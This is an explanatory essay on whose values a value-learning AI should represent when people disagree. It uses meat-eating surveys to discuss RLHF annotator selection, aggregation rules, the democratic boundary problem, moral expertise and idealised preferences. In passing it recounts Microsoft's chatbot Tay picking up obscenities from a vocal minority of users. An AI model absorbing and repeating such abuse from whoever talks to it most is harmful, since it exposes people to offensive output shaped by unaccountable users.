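# Whose values a value-learning system should represent when people disagree: choosing which respondents or authors count

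## How a model comes to learn particular people's values

A value-learning system is an AI system that infers its standards of good and bad conduct from what people say, choose or write. Researchers call this a bottom-up approach, in contrast to a top-down one, in which designers choose an ethical view and build it in. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, traces the distinction to one of the earliest surveys of the field. Language models such as ChatGPT, the most familiar value-learning systems, learn from text people have published and from people's comparisons of the models' answers. Since people disagree about right and wrong, it matters which people a system learns from.

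Suppose a developer wants a model to learn whether eating meat is permissible. The developer could poll the public, poll professional ethicists, or train the model on ethicists' published papers.

*What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports that 96% of US adults see eating meat as morally acceptable or not a moral issue. Pew Research Center (2026), which ran the survey, found that 41% consider it acceptable, 54% say it is not a moral issue and 4% consider it wrong.

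Ethicists, by contrast, lean toward judging meat-eating morally bad. In 2009 the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust asked professors to rate regularly eating the meat of mammals on a nine-point scale from very morally bad to very morally good. Schwitzgebel (2009) reported in *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat* that 59.7% of 196 ethicists rated it on the bad side, compared with 44.7% of 206 other philosophers and 19.6% of 168 professors outside philosophy.

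Comparing 4% with 59.7% gives only a rough measure of the gap, because the two surveys are sixteen years apart and a rating just below neutral on a scale is a milder judgment than "morally wrong". Pew also let respondents answer "not a moral issue", and more than half did. The comparison with the other professors is sounder because they answered the same question in the same survey as the ethicists, who were still three times as likely to object.

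Published papers contain yet another mix of views, because they record arguments and not how many people hold each view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Vegetarianism* sets out the best-known argument against industrial farming, which is that causing animals pain to produce food is wrong when there are readily available alternatives, and industrial farms cause such pain. According to the entry, no one in the current literature denies that industrial farms make animals suffer. Those who defend meat production deny that animals have moral status, or argue that farmers and animals have a kind of bargain in which the animals get protection in return for an early death. It is harder to say how much has been published on each side. Washington State University's *New Publication*, an announcement of a book in favour of ethical meat-eating, describes publishing in food ethics as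 largely dominated by vegetarian titles, but people promoting a book have good reason to make it look rare.

### Who counts, and how

The developer's three options involve different kinds of people, which a few terms help to distinguish. The target population is the people whose views a sample should represent, such as US adults for Pew and ethics professors for Schwitzgebel and Rust. Researchers write to the people on a list, which is called the sampling frame. For written work, the frame is the collection from which the developer takes the texts. A list of philosophers compiled from departmental websites, for example, will miss some who belong on it and include others who have left the profession. A respondent is a person on the frame who answers.

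A published author is someone whose views reach the system through published text, whether or not anyone asked for those views. An annotator is someone a developer pays or recruits to judge or compare a model's outputs for training.

Three further terms come from Baum (2020), *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*. People have standing if their views count. Measurement is the procedure for finding out what each of them thinks, and aggregation is the rule that combines their views into one standard or output. Baum argues that designers have to settle all three at the outset, because a system cannot work out whose views count without a prior rule about whom to ask.

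A difference between groups of people can disappear when their values are measured another way. Schwitzgebel and Rust also asked the professors whether they had eaten the meat of a mammal at their last evening meal. Of the ethicists, 37.4% said they had, compared with 33.0% of other philosophers and 45.4% of professors in other departments, and the ethicists did not differ detectably from either group. A system that learned from ethicists' stated views would oppose eating meat, but one that learned from their reported meals could hardly distinguish them from other professors. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) also compared stated views with reported behavior on seven other moral issues, including voting, charitable giving and answering students' emails.

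The public's answers also shift with the question. In Faunalytics' *Animals, Food, and Technology Survey 2020*, 50.7% of respondents supported radical policy changes such as banning factory farming, and 35.6% wanted to end all animal farming. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the 4% who told Pew that eating meat is wrong. Perhaps many people object to animal farming but not to eating meat, or perhaps they readily agree with whatever statement a survey presents. Either way, a developer who decides to ask the public still has to choose which questions to ask.

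The aggregation rule can change the result even when the people and their answers stay the same. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that in 2020, 48.0% of 1,764 professional philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that eating meat is permissible, 26.5% toward vegetarianism and 18.4% toward veganism. If the rule picks the most common view, the philosophers' collective view is that eating meat is permissible. If it requires a majority, they have no collective view. A rule that keeps the shares would have the model answer that philosophers are split.

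### The routes from people to model

People's views enter a language model at several stages, and different people count at each.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer gathers a very large body of text and has the model predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. After each batch, the developer's software adjusts the model's parameters to make what people wrote more probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this as the stage at which a model picks up linguistic patterns, factual knowledge and some ability to reason. The model also picks up opinions, because to predict the next sentence of an ethics paper, it has to learn what ethicists tend to conclude.

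Pretraining represents published authors roughly in proportion to how many pages they have published. Other things being equal, an ethicist with forty articles on meat has about forty times as much influence as a colleague with one, and a colleague with firm views who never wrote them down has none. The procedure does not include consulting or informing these authors. They wrote for other readers, and many wrote before language models existed.

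Developers then usually have people write example answers for the model to imitate. Good examples are expensive, and most people find it easier to compare two answers than to compose an ideal one. That is the attraction of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which runs on comparisons. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps:

1. Annotators rank alternative outputs by some criterion, such as which is less harmful.
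2. If several annotators judged the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority rule.
3. The developer uses the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that gives any output a score.
4. The developer adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often.

In the meat case, an annotator might pick between an answer that calls eating beef wrong and one that calls it a personal choice. The reward model generalises from many such picks, so the annotators' leanings can also affect answers to questions none of them saw.

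Those annotators are rarely a sample of any obvious population. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) collects what the AI company Anthropic disclosed about a 2022 project. Anthropic hired mainly US workers on the crowdwork site MTurk, choosing the most prolific, and later added others through the freelancing site Upwork. About 68% were white, some 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's education. Anthropic has written that outside data-work platforms engage and manage the workers for its later Claude 3 and Claude 4 models. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), major developers virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022, so outsiders can now learn little about who they are.

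Annotators know that they are judging a machine's answers, but whether they know that their own values count depends a good deal on the instructions. Coyne points out that asking which answer best fits company policy calls for the designers' judgment, while asking someone "as a representative of the community" calls for something quite different. An annotator applying company policy should set aside any personal view about meat, so the designers are in effect the people with standing.

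Some people become annotators without signing up for the work. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presumes that the choice helps train a later reward model. A user who picks the friendlier answer may not think of the choice as anything like a vote.

Direct preference optimisation removes the reward model. The developer takes the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers and adjusts the language model directly, so that the preferred answer gains probability over the rejected one, relative to an earlier copy of the model. Liu and colleagues derive the method from the same objective as RLHF and find that it keeps the same basic assumptions about how preferences produce choices. The method is simpler to run than RLHF, but it doesn't change whose values the model learns, because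 the comparisons still come from the same annotators under the same instructions.

A developer can also ask a group of people, before training, what a model should and should not do. Somebody condenses their replies into written principles, and a model then judges outputs against those principles in place of annotators. Group members know that their views count, but may not realize how much depends on how the principles are worded. Vegetarians and cattle farmers could both agree to "treat animals with respect", and a model applying that principle will interpret it using what it learned from pretraining text.

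The effects of these routes accumulate. A developer who decides to ask the public about meat will normally start from a model already trained on a great deal of published argument, including any ethics papers in the collection. Choosing the public as the source therefore adds the public's views to the authors' views rather than replacing them.

### Noise and division

Members of any group that a developer might consult will disagree with each other, and the right response depends on why. A population is noisy if its members share a standard but sometimes misjudge what it requires, and divided if they hold different standards, which each member may be applying correctly.

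On Schwitzgebel and Rust's scale, 1 means very morally bad, 3 somewhat bad and 5 neutral. Suppose four people all think meat-eating is somewhat bad, but they fill in the form in a hurry and mark 2, 3, 3 and 4. Their errors cancel, and the average of 3 recovers what each of them believes. If instead two of them think meat-eating is very bad and two see nothing wrong with it, they mark 1, 1, 5 and 5. The average is still 3, but nobody holds that view, and polling four hundred more people of the same two kinds would only make the average more precise.

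A developer might still want to use the middle figure as a compromise, much as people accept majority rule to settle a dispute that has to be settled. But the developer would need to defend that choice as fair, and could not present the figure as what the group thinks.

Standard preference training treats disagreement between annotators as noise. Liu and colleagues note that the usual model assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism. A common refinement rates each annotator's reliability by how closely their choices follow a single underlying ranking. Under this method, a committed vegetarian among meat-eaters can look like someone who is not paying attention.

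Screening annotators can have a similar effect before training starts. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI selected annotators for GPT-3 who agreed with one another at a high rate (76%), while Anthropic's researchers observed 63% agreement among theirs. In the 2022 project that *Decoding Alignment* describes, Anthropic did not filter workers by agreement. Screening for agreement makes sense if the dissenters are careless, but if they hold a different standard, it removes some of the people on one side of a real dispute. Coyne therefore considers measures of agreement inappropriate when annotators are meant to represent a population. For community standards, Coyne prefers to give the developer the percentage on each side, because the developer wants to know how opinion is spread.

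A lot of the disagreement in preference data probably reflects real differences of opinion. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that a picture usually has a correct label, whereas two annotators can legitimately prefer different answers. Experts disagree too, which *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) attributes to the different normative frameworks its experts brought to the task.

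*Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguity, along with differences in values, as a source of disagreement. One reader of Schwitzgebel's results objected to factory farming but not to eating mammals as such, and was unsure how to answer the survey question. Two people with that same view could answer on opposite sides of neutral.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* acknowledges that real variation is hard to tell from error in practice. Asking the same people again after an interval would help. Careless respondents' answers should change, while people with different standards should keep differing in the same way. Repeating the questions would not catch everything, because some people have no view and answer only because the form requires it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) treats such missing preferences as a separate problem from conflicting ones, and one that developers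 have to deal with before they aggregate anything. Pew's 54% may include both people with a view and people without one, since a person could tick "not a moral issue" after concluding that animals have no moral status, or without ever having thought about it.

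## Why people are consulted, and who has a claim to be counted

How a developer should treat an annotator who disagrees with everyone else depends on why the developer hired annotators. Coyne distinguishes three roles annotators might have: extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence, or exercising authority of their own. Each role calls for different people, and papers on RLHF seldom make clear which role they mean.

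### Extension, evidence and authority

Designers who use annotators to extend their own judgment already know, more or less, what they want. They lack the time to judge every case, so they hire people to answer as they would. If they disagree with an answer, they can overrule it. For example, when OpenAI's researchers trained InstructGPT in 2022, a forerunner of ChatGPT, they wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

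Annotators supply evidence when they know something the designers do not. It would be irrational for the designers to ignore that evidence, even if it is unwelcome. It may be about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether people find a song lyric offensive. Coyne treats Anthropic's 2022 project as an example of consulting people for evidence, because the researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

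Annotators with authority count because of who they are. A legislature's vote gives a government reason to act even when the government thinks the vote was mistaken, and Coyne imagines annotators forming a "mini-legislature" with this kind of authority. A lone crowdworker doesn't have it, but Coyne suggests a group might if it were a random or representative sample of the population and the company agreed to follow its decisions. One of the nearest existing methods is jury learning, which models each annotator separately and lets the system's user choose which groups decide and in what proportion. It still falls short of a legislature, because a real jury would lose much of its authority if one of the parties picked the jurors.

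These jobs have different consequences for recruitment and for outliers, the annotators whose answers differ most from the rest:

| What annotators are for | Whom to recruit | What to do with outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to answer as the designers would | Correct them or drop them |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Suspect an error, but check whether they have noticed something others missed |
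| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Keep them, in proportion to their numbers |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Keep them, and let a fair rule decide whether they prevail |

The check on outliers matters most for questions about harm, because people in the group an output would hurt may see a danger that everyone else misses. For these questions, Coyne wants a varied pool of annotators, even if it does not match the population's proportions.

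In the meat case, designers who want to extend their own judgment would hire people who share their view of beef. Designers who think there is a fact about whether eating beef is wrong would look for people good at finding it, perhaps ethicists, if they believe in moral expertise. Those who want to know what Americans think would survey them, as Pew did. Those who think the public has a right to decide would draw names by lot and accept the result.

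Mixing these jobs causes trouble. A company that selects annotators for agreeing with it cannot claim that they represent the public. Annotators also cannot aim at both the designers' opinion and the truth, unless the two coincide or the designers only want the model to follow the truth. Evidence and authority combine more easily. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to get it right and partly because jurors are chosen by lottery. Coyne takes this comparison from the philosopher David Estlund.

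Coyne finds this kind of confusion in well-known projects. Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret harmlessness for themselves but also ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases. Coyne argues that the channel diluted the independent judgment Anthropic was paying for, but allows that it may have been necessary. OpenAI asked its annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear by whose standards. One annotator may then guess at company policy while another follows their conscience, and the reward model learns from a mix of both. Coyne suspects that this partly explains why annotators so often disagree.

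Coyne is particularly concerned about companies that present their annotators as experts or representatives while keeping control. If the model causes harm, some of the responsibility seems to have passed to the annotators, although the company made the decisions.

To avoid these muddles, Coyne would split annotation into separate tasks and give each its own annotators and rules. Annotators can serve as evidence on questions with an independent answer, like the medicine dose, and on questions about what a community thinks. A company may follow its own taste on a chatbot's tone because it owns the product. Coyne recommends authority for deciding whether a chatbot should take a stance in a political controversy. When reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the matter, annotators cannot supply evidence, so only extension and authority remain.

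Philosophers dispute whether any independent standard settles questions like the one about meat, so the developer has to take a side in metaethics, the study of what moral judgments are about, before knowing whom to hire.

### Reasons for following society's views

Seth Baum applies Coyne's question to society as a whole. He asks why a designer should want a system to follow people's views at all, when the designer could pick an ethical theory and build it in, and he finds three justifications.

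The procedural justification is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky appealed to it in 2004, writing that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

The abstention justification is that designers would rather not do ethics themselves, so they pass the question to society. A designer may reasonably hesitate to build any moral theory into a machine, because every theory devised so far faces serious objections.

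According to the wise-crowd justification, many people together will reach better moral views than one person would. Baum points out that this is hard to reconcile with the procedural justification, which was supposed to keep the designer's ethics out. Calling the crowd's views better requires a standard, and that standard can't be the crowd's own views, because any crowd would meet it. It has to come from an ethical view the designer already holds.

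Someone who favors consulting many people might reply that a designer can believe in right answers without claiming to know them. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius, 2004) recounts a result that gives this some support, from the eighteenth-century mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. If voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters who each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

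But the result reverses when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. The designer therefore needs to know whether people are more likely to be right than wrong, and moral questions have no list of correct answers to check against. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has raised the possibility that large parts of humanity have "base or evil preferences". So the designer may not need a complete ethical theory to rely on the crowd, but does need some moral grounds for trusting it.

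Baum mainly argues that asking society does not spare designers from making ethical choices of their own, and leaves open whether crowds are wise.

### Why a vote cannot settle who votes

Even a system that worked out for itself whose views to follow would first need a rule about whom to ask. If it instead learned by watching how people treat one another, the designer would still have to tell it which people to watch.

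Baum compares this to the history of the vote. Women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. If the men had voted the other way, the women would have had no vote with which to object. For the same reason, Baum argues, designers cannot "let the AI figure it out".

Designers can give people standing without intending to. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, so anyone who talked to it had a say, and those who did so most often had the most influence. A vocal minority soon taught it obscenities. Baum sees no sign that Microsoft meant Tay to learn its ethics from users, but it learned its principles of conduct from them.

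Political theorists call the question of who should take part in a democratic decision the boundary problem. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, illustrates it with Northern Ireland. A Unionist and an Irish nationalist could both be dedicated democrats and still disagree about whether a peace treaty should go to voters in Northern Ireland alone, or also to those in the rest of the United Kingdom, or in the Irish Republic. A referendum on who should vote would not help, because they would disagree about who should vote in that referendum too, and so on without end. Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory cannot settle disputes about its own boundaries.

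Arrhenius accepts that voting can't settle who ought to vote, but thinks democratic theory still has something to offer. Utilitarians hold that an act is right if it maximises well-being, but they don't use that principle to decide what well-being is. Democrats can likewise work out who ought to vote without holding a vote, by arguing about what interests people have and how a decision would affect them.

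In *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021) add that a decision can be democratic even if the arrangements behind it were not. They imagine a monarch who decrees fair voting rules just before handing power to the people. The people never chose those rules, but a vote held under them would still be democratic.

It would be odd if democratic theory did not address how to choose the group. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson quote the political philosopher Robert Goodin's 2007 remark that this would be "powerfully permissive", because no way of choosing the group could violate democratic principles. For example, a company could poll its own shareholders about the ethics of its chatbot and call the result democratic.

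These replies mean that a developer's consultation isn't worthless merely because nobody voted on whom to consult. But the developer must still justify the choice of people, and the justification depends on what the consultation is for. According to Arrhenius, someone who values democracy as a fair distribution of power has reason to include whoever a decision affects, while someone who values it for reaching correct answers should include people according to their competence. Coyne's distinction between authority and evidence divides annotators in the same way.

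### Users, citizens, humanity and beyond

Counting the users is the simplest rule, and for some questions it is plausibly right. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, give the example of someone who considers nudity intrinsically wrong and wants their phone to block it. If the phone applied the average view of millions of users, it would override the owner on a matter that is the owner's business. They draw on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that a collective decision rule should leave certain matters to individuals.

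Many of a user's choices affect other people. A self-driving car that learns from its occupants may learn to drive fast, which saves them time but pollutes the air for everyone else. Seth Baum cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how engineers programmed the car. Across a worldwide fleet, that difference adds up to an enormous amount of energy, and much of the harm falls on people who never ride in these cars.

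In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that a system is only ever aligned relative to some principal, so the same system can serve its users well and bystanders badly. In economics, a principal is someone on whose behalf another acts, as a manager acts for a shareholder. LaCroix uses "shareholders" broadly, for everyone who builds, deploys, regulates, uses or profits from a system, and "stakeholders" for everyone it affects. The groups overlap, but LaCroix expects the most serious failures where they do not.

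A developer could count citizens instead. Countries already have electoral rolls, which would make a convenient sampling frame, and people who must obey the same laws have a good claim to make those laws together. The main objection is that decisions also affect people in other countries. Arrhenius imagines the US government planning a nuclear test either in Nevada, where the fallout would harm Americans, or near the border, where the wind would carry it into Mexico. In a referendum, US citizens vote overwhelmingly for the border. If only citizens count, this decision is democratic, even though the Mexicans exposed to the fallout had no vote.

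Sweden built its Barsebäck nuclear plant just across the water from Copenhagen, and the Danes, who would arguably have suffered most in a serious accident, had hardly any say in the decision. A chatbot that people use in a hundred countries raises the same difficulty in each.

Some theorists would replace citizenship with a rule that everyone bound by the laws should have a say. Arrhenius argues that, on a natural reading, this rule would give everyone in the world a say. On that reading, South Africa's laws bind even a Swede who has never been there, because she could be prosecuted if she went and broke them.

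Arrhenius prefers the all-affected principle, under which people should have influence over decisions that relevantly affect them, and more influence the more they are affected. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, argues that people without a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are likely to be at the mercy of forces they can't control. The principle also fits the ordinary judgment that Icelanders shouldn't decide what schools in Waco, Texas, teach, but may have a say over the teachers' hairspray if it destroys the ozone layer. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, would weight each person's vote on a decision only by how much that decision affects the person's interests.

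Critics complain that the principle would require a new electorate for every decision. Arrhenius replies that it is an ideal for judging practical arrangements, not instructions for running elections. That is a fair reply, but it is harder to say what counts as being affected. Someone may be so disgusted by a neighbour's bedroom activities that their well-being suffers, yet Arrhenius thinks they should have no power over those activities. A developer would have to decide similar cases. A vegetarian might be upset that a chatbot gives other people beef recipes, and a cattle farmer might lose income if it refused. Whether either should have a say depends on which interests matter, which is the kind of ethical question the consultation was supposed to answer.

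*Defining the demos* objects to the principle on different grounds. Voting is something agents do, and not everyone with interests is an agent. The paper proposes letting almost any group run its own affairs, provided that it does not harm outsiders. Applied to AI, this would let users decide how a system treats them but forbid them to make it harm anyone else. This division is attractive, but somebody still has to define harm. People who think that buying meat harms animals, for example, would not consider it a private choice.

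Counting all of humanity avoids having to work out whom each decision affects, and it looks fair for systems with global effects. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues that in an ideal world anyone could vote, although there should still be limits on what they may vote about.

LaCroix objects that humanity as a whole agrees on almost nothing specific. The more people a designer includes, the fewer values they all share, until only abstractions such as justice and welfare are left, which are too vague to determine what a system should do. This objection is decisive against looking for values that everyone holds. It is weaker against rules that allow for disagreement, such as majority voting or averaging, though LaCroix thinks averaging hides legitimate differences between groups.

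In practice, "all of humanity" tends to have exceptions. Seth Baum asks whether it includes serial killers, whom many would want to leave out. Excluding people as unfit requires a definition of unfitness, and ideas about madness have changed greatly over the centuries. Elections also routinely leave out children because they lack the capacity to make reasoned judgments, and about a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Parents can speak for them to some extent, but the young hold different views on some issues. Baum's example is their greater acceptance of gay and transgender people.

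The case for counting more than living humans is that others also have a lot at stake. Earth should remain habitable for on the order of a few billion years, so future people could vastly outnumber those alive now. They cannot rely on the present generation to look after them, because people tend to care less about the future than about the present. Animals can rely on humans even less. Baum imagines robots that run factory farms and learn their values only from humans. Such robots might treat livestock as badly as people do now, or worse, if they learn indifference from a manager and replace farmhands who might have felt some sympathy.

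The main objection to counting animals and unborn people is that nobody can ask them what they think. A living human has to answer for them, and a vegetarian and a cattle farmer would give very different answers for a cow. Giving animals standing therefore means deciding which humans speak for them.

If every future person had an equal vote, the present generation's votes would count for almost nothing. If AI systems ever deserve standing too, anyone able to copy the software could create as many voters as they liked. Baum compares denying AI systems the vote for that reason to apartheid, under which South Africa's white minority disenfranchised the black majority. But giving AI systems the vote could hand them control.

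### Whether idealised views remove the problem

A designer might hope to avoid these choices by having the AI follow what people would think after enough reflection, instead of what they think now. If everyone's views agreed after that reflection, it would hardly matter whose views the AI began with. A well-known version of this idea is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 for an AI far more intelligent than any human and powerful enough to take over the world. The AI would work out what people would want if they were as intelligent as it is and, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "had grown up farther together", and then act on that.

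Nobody knows whether they would agree. Some theorists expect all superintelligent beings to arrive at the same values but, as Baum points out, designers can't count on it. Professional philosophers have reflected on such questions longer than most people, yet the PhilPapers survey found them split over eating meat. That is only weak evidence, since philosophers are far less intelligent than the beings the proposal imagines.

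If people's idealised views differ, who has standing matters as much as it did before idealisation. Yudkowsky's AI would follow the volition of humankind, and Baum uses posthumans, people greatly enhanced by technology, to show how much depends on that choice. In a 2016 poll, most Americans opposed a range of enhancement technologies. If humanity would still prefer, on reflection, to stay as it is, an AI that followed humanity alone might prevent posthumans from ever existing. If posthumans also had standing, their wish to exist would count against that preference. Extrapolating people's views can't settle whether posthumans should have standing, because the result depends on whose views the AI extrapolates.

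Supporters of the proposal could answer that wiser humans would care about animals and future beings anyway, so these need no standing of their own. That prediction about humans may be true, but if it is false, the animals would bear the consequences.

The designer also has to specify what idealising involves. Yudkowsky wanted people's imagined reflection to happen in the company of others, because he thought social life makes people nicer. Baum replies that groups are prone to conformity and favouritism, and that much of the best moral philosophy came from people working largely alone. The designer would also have to decide how long the reflection should last and what to do with any contradictions that remain.

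Baum also doubts that reflection reliably improves people's views. The philosopher David Benatar reasoned his way to the conclusion that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum thinks this conclusion is worse than whatever Benatar believed before. The example is less persuasive than the one about posthumans, because Baum is judging Benatar's conclusion by common sense, and a believer in idealised views would say that reflection should correct common sense. But a designer who chose idealised views would be taking the believer's side in that dispute.

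### Whether social choice avoids moral commitments

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik argue that combining people's views moves moral commitments elsewhere without removing them, and often makes them harder to see. They begin with a system that reasons about ethics directly and has to decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. They give one reason for removing the post, that it protects children, and one against, that a historical document would be lost. They give two reasons for leaving it up, that the picture is historically important and that it is in the public domain, and one against.

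If the system permits any option with at least two points in its favour, it must leave the picture up. If a single point against an option rules it out, neither option is permissible. The facts are the same under both rules, so choosing between the rules is a moral choice.

A company could try to avoid making the decision itself by asking the public. It would then have to decide whom to ask, how to find out what they think and how to combine the answers, and those decisions could change the outcome just as much. Phan Thi Kim Phúc, the girl in the photograph, is still alive. Should she have one vote like everybody else? Kevin Baum and Slavkovik think a person's identity sometimes matters morally, so they are wary of anonymity, the requirement that a voting rule ignore who cast which vote.

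They direct this argument partly against Conitzer and colleagues, who maintain in a 2024 position paper that social choice should guide AI alignment. Social choice theory is the study of rules for combining individual preferences into collective decisions. The case for using it is that developers who train on many people's feedback are already combining preferences, often without considering what their method does. According to Coyne, one of the main worries behind the proposal is that existing methods ignore minorities.

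The properties that Conitzer and colleagues emphasise in a good rule include strategy-proofness, meaning nobody can get a better result by misreporting their views, and independence of clones, meaning that adding a near-copy of an option should not change the outcome. For example, suppose a developer using the PhilPapers figures offered two nearly identical wordings of the view that eating meat is permissible, and its supporters divided evenly between them. Each wording would get 24.0%, and vegetarianism, at 26.5%, would become the most common view without anyone having changed their mind.

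The two sides are closer than they seem, since Kevin Baum and Slavkovik do not want developers to abandon social choice. They think that, because people disagree about moral principles, the best available process is one with explicit assumptions that is open to scrutiny and revision. Social choice theory can help with this. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet every condition on a short list of reasonable ones, so developers know they must give up at least one and can say which. But Arrow's proof, like the theory generally, takes the set of voters as given, so it helps developers much more with how to count votes than with deciding whose votes to count.

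Seth Baum concludes that deciding whom to count can matter more than deciding whether to consult people at all. Consulting people does reduce how much designers impose their own views. But a system that follows people's views and gives future generations standing may behave much like a utilitarian system that counts future generations' welfare. Either system might make a self-driving car save energy, but might let it speed if future people were left out.

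## Whether experts should stand in for everyone else

A developer could narrow the choice by learning only from people who have thought hard about ethics. This would make a large difference in the meat case, where ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to judge meat-eating morally bad. If they object because they understand the question better, a model that learned from them would be better than one that learned from the public. But a profession can also end up with unusual views because of who joins it and what its members read.

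### What moral philosophers are good at

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that ethicists can be moral experts because they know the relevant concepts and arguments and have ample time to gather facts and think. Others credit philosophers with more specific skills. These include noticing when a case description is ambiguous and telling which of its details matter, according to Rini's *How not to test for philosophical expertise*. Someone who has taught food ethics for ten years has probably heard every common objection to vegetarianism and several replies to each, while a member of the public who answers a survey may be considering the question for the first time.

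It is less clear that these skills lead philosophers to correct answers. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) distinguishes two senses of "moral expert". A strong expert knows, or at least reliably believes, the correct moral position and can work out what follows from it. A weak expert knows the positions that philosophers currently take seriously and can work out what follows from each, without knowing which is correct. For example, a weak expert can point out that someone who thinks animals don't matter because they cannot reason will have trouble explaining why babies do. That doesn't settle whether animals matter, because the listener could give up either belief.

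Mintz-Woo argues that philosophers are well placed to be weak experts, but does not assume that they are strong ones. Even if one group did reach true moral beliefs more often than others, nobody has a generally reliable way to identify it. Chess players and weather forecasters find out how well they did, but an ethicist who concludes that eating beef is wrong gets no such feedback. People usually become experts by having their mistakes corrected, so some critics doubt that philosophical training could produce philosophical expertise. Mintz-Woo also disputes Singer's point about time. Having time to think helps people become experts, but a good chess player sees the right move faster than a novice.

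The philosopher Kai Nielsen wrote in 1987 that philosophers have no special technique for moral problems that a lawyer, a novelist or a historian lacks. Mintz-Woo grants that other people can think just as carefully, but replies that moral philosophers generally know more about moral theories and how to use them. David Archard raised another objection in 2011, arguing that moral philosophy builds on common-sense morality. If so, philosophers can hardly claim to see moral truths that the public cannot.

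Archard's objection is not decisive, because experts often start from common knowledge and go beyond it. Linguists, for instance, start from native speakers' sense of which sentences sound right and work out rules that few speakers could state. But a linguist whose rules contradicted what nearly all speakers accept would normally revise the rules. An ethicist whose theory condemns what 96% of the public accepts may revise the theory or decide that the public is wrong, and philosophers disagree about when each response is right.

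The distinction between strong and weak expertise affects what a developer should collect. A strong expert's verdict on eating meat would be worth copying, whereas a weak expert's is one more opinion, although their explanation of the arguments could be very useful. Some philosophers also think that a person who accepts a moral claim merely because someone said so does not really know it, or deserves less credit for acting on it. If they are right, a chatbot that passes on the ethicists' conclusion does little for its users even when the conclusion is true, and would do better to explain the reasons.

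### Knowing better and having the right to decide

Even if a developer could identify strong experts, their expertise may not give them the right to decide for everyone else. David Estlund calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy in his 2008 book *Democratic Authority*. His reply to people who claim a right to rule because they know best is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor, for example, may know exactly what a patient should eat but has no right to force the patient to eat it.

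Estlund accepts that some people may know better than others what a government should do. He denies that this entitles them to rule, because power over people needs a justification that everyone with a reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. A cattle farmer, for example, may suspect that food ethics attracts people who already dislike farming. The suspicion may be mistaken, but it is not unreasonable, and a panel of ethicists can't dispel it by declaring itself competent.

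The make-up of the profession strengthens the farmer's case. John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated citizens extra votes. Estlund objected that educated people may share biases, such as those of class or race, and that these may do more harm than their education does good. People can reasonably worry about such biases even if they can't identify them. Few ethics professors have worked in a slaughterhouse, herded goats for a living or relied on cheap meat to feed a family, so a panel of ethicists could overlook considerations that are obvious to people who have.

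Estlund was writing about states, which force people to obey, so the objection applies less directly to a chatbot. A user who asks about eating meat and gets an ethicist's answer can ignore it. The objection becomes stronger when a model acts on the answer, for instance by dropping beef from the menus it plans for a hospital, or when most people get their answers from the same few models. In those cases, the developer needs to give the people affected some say, which is what Coyne means by annotators with authority. Experts can still advise those people, as civil servants advise a legislature.

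### What difference moral facts would make

The choice between experts and the public also depends on what moral judgments are about. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If eating beef is wrong in this sense, people's answers are evidence about whether it is wrong, and a developer should prefer answers from the people who judge most accurately. By leaving out the public, the developer would lose only the information in the public's answers.

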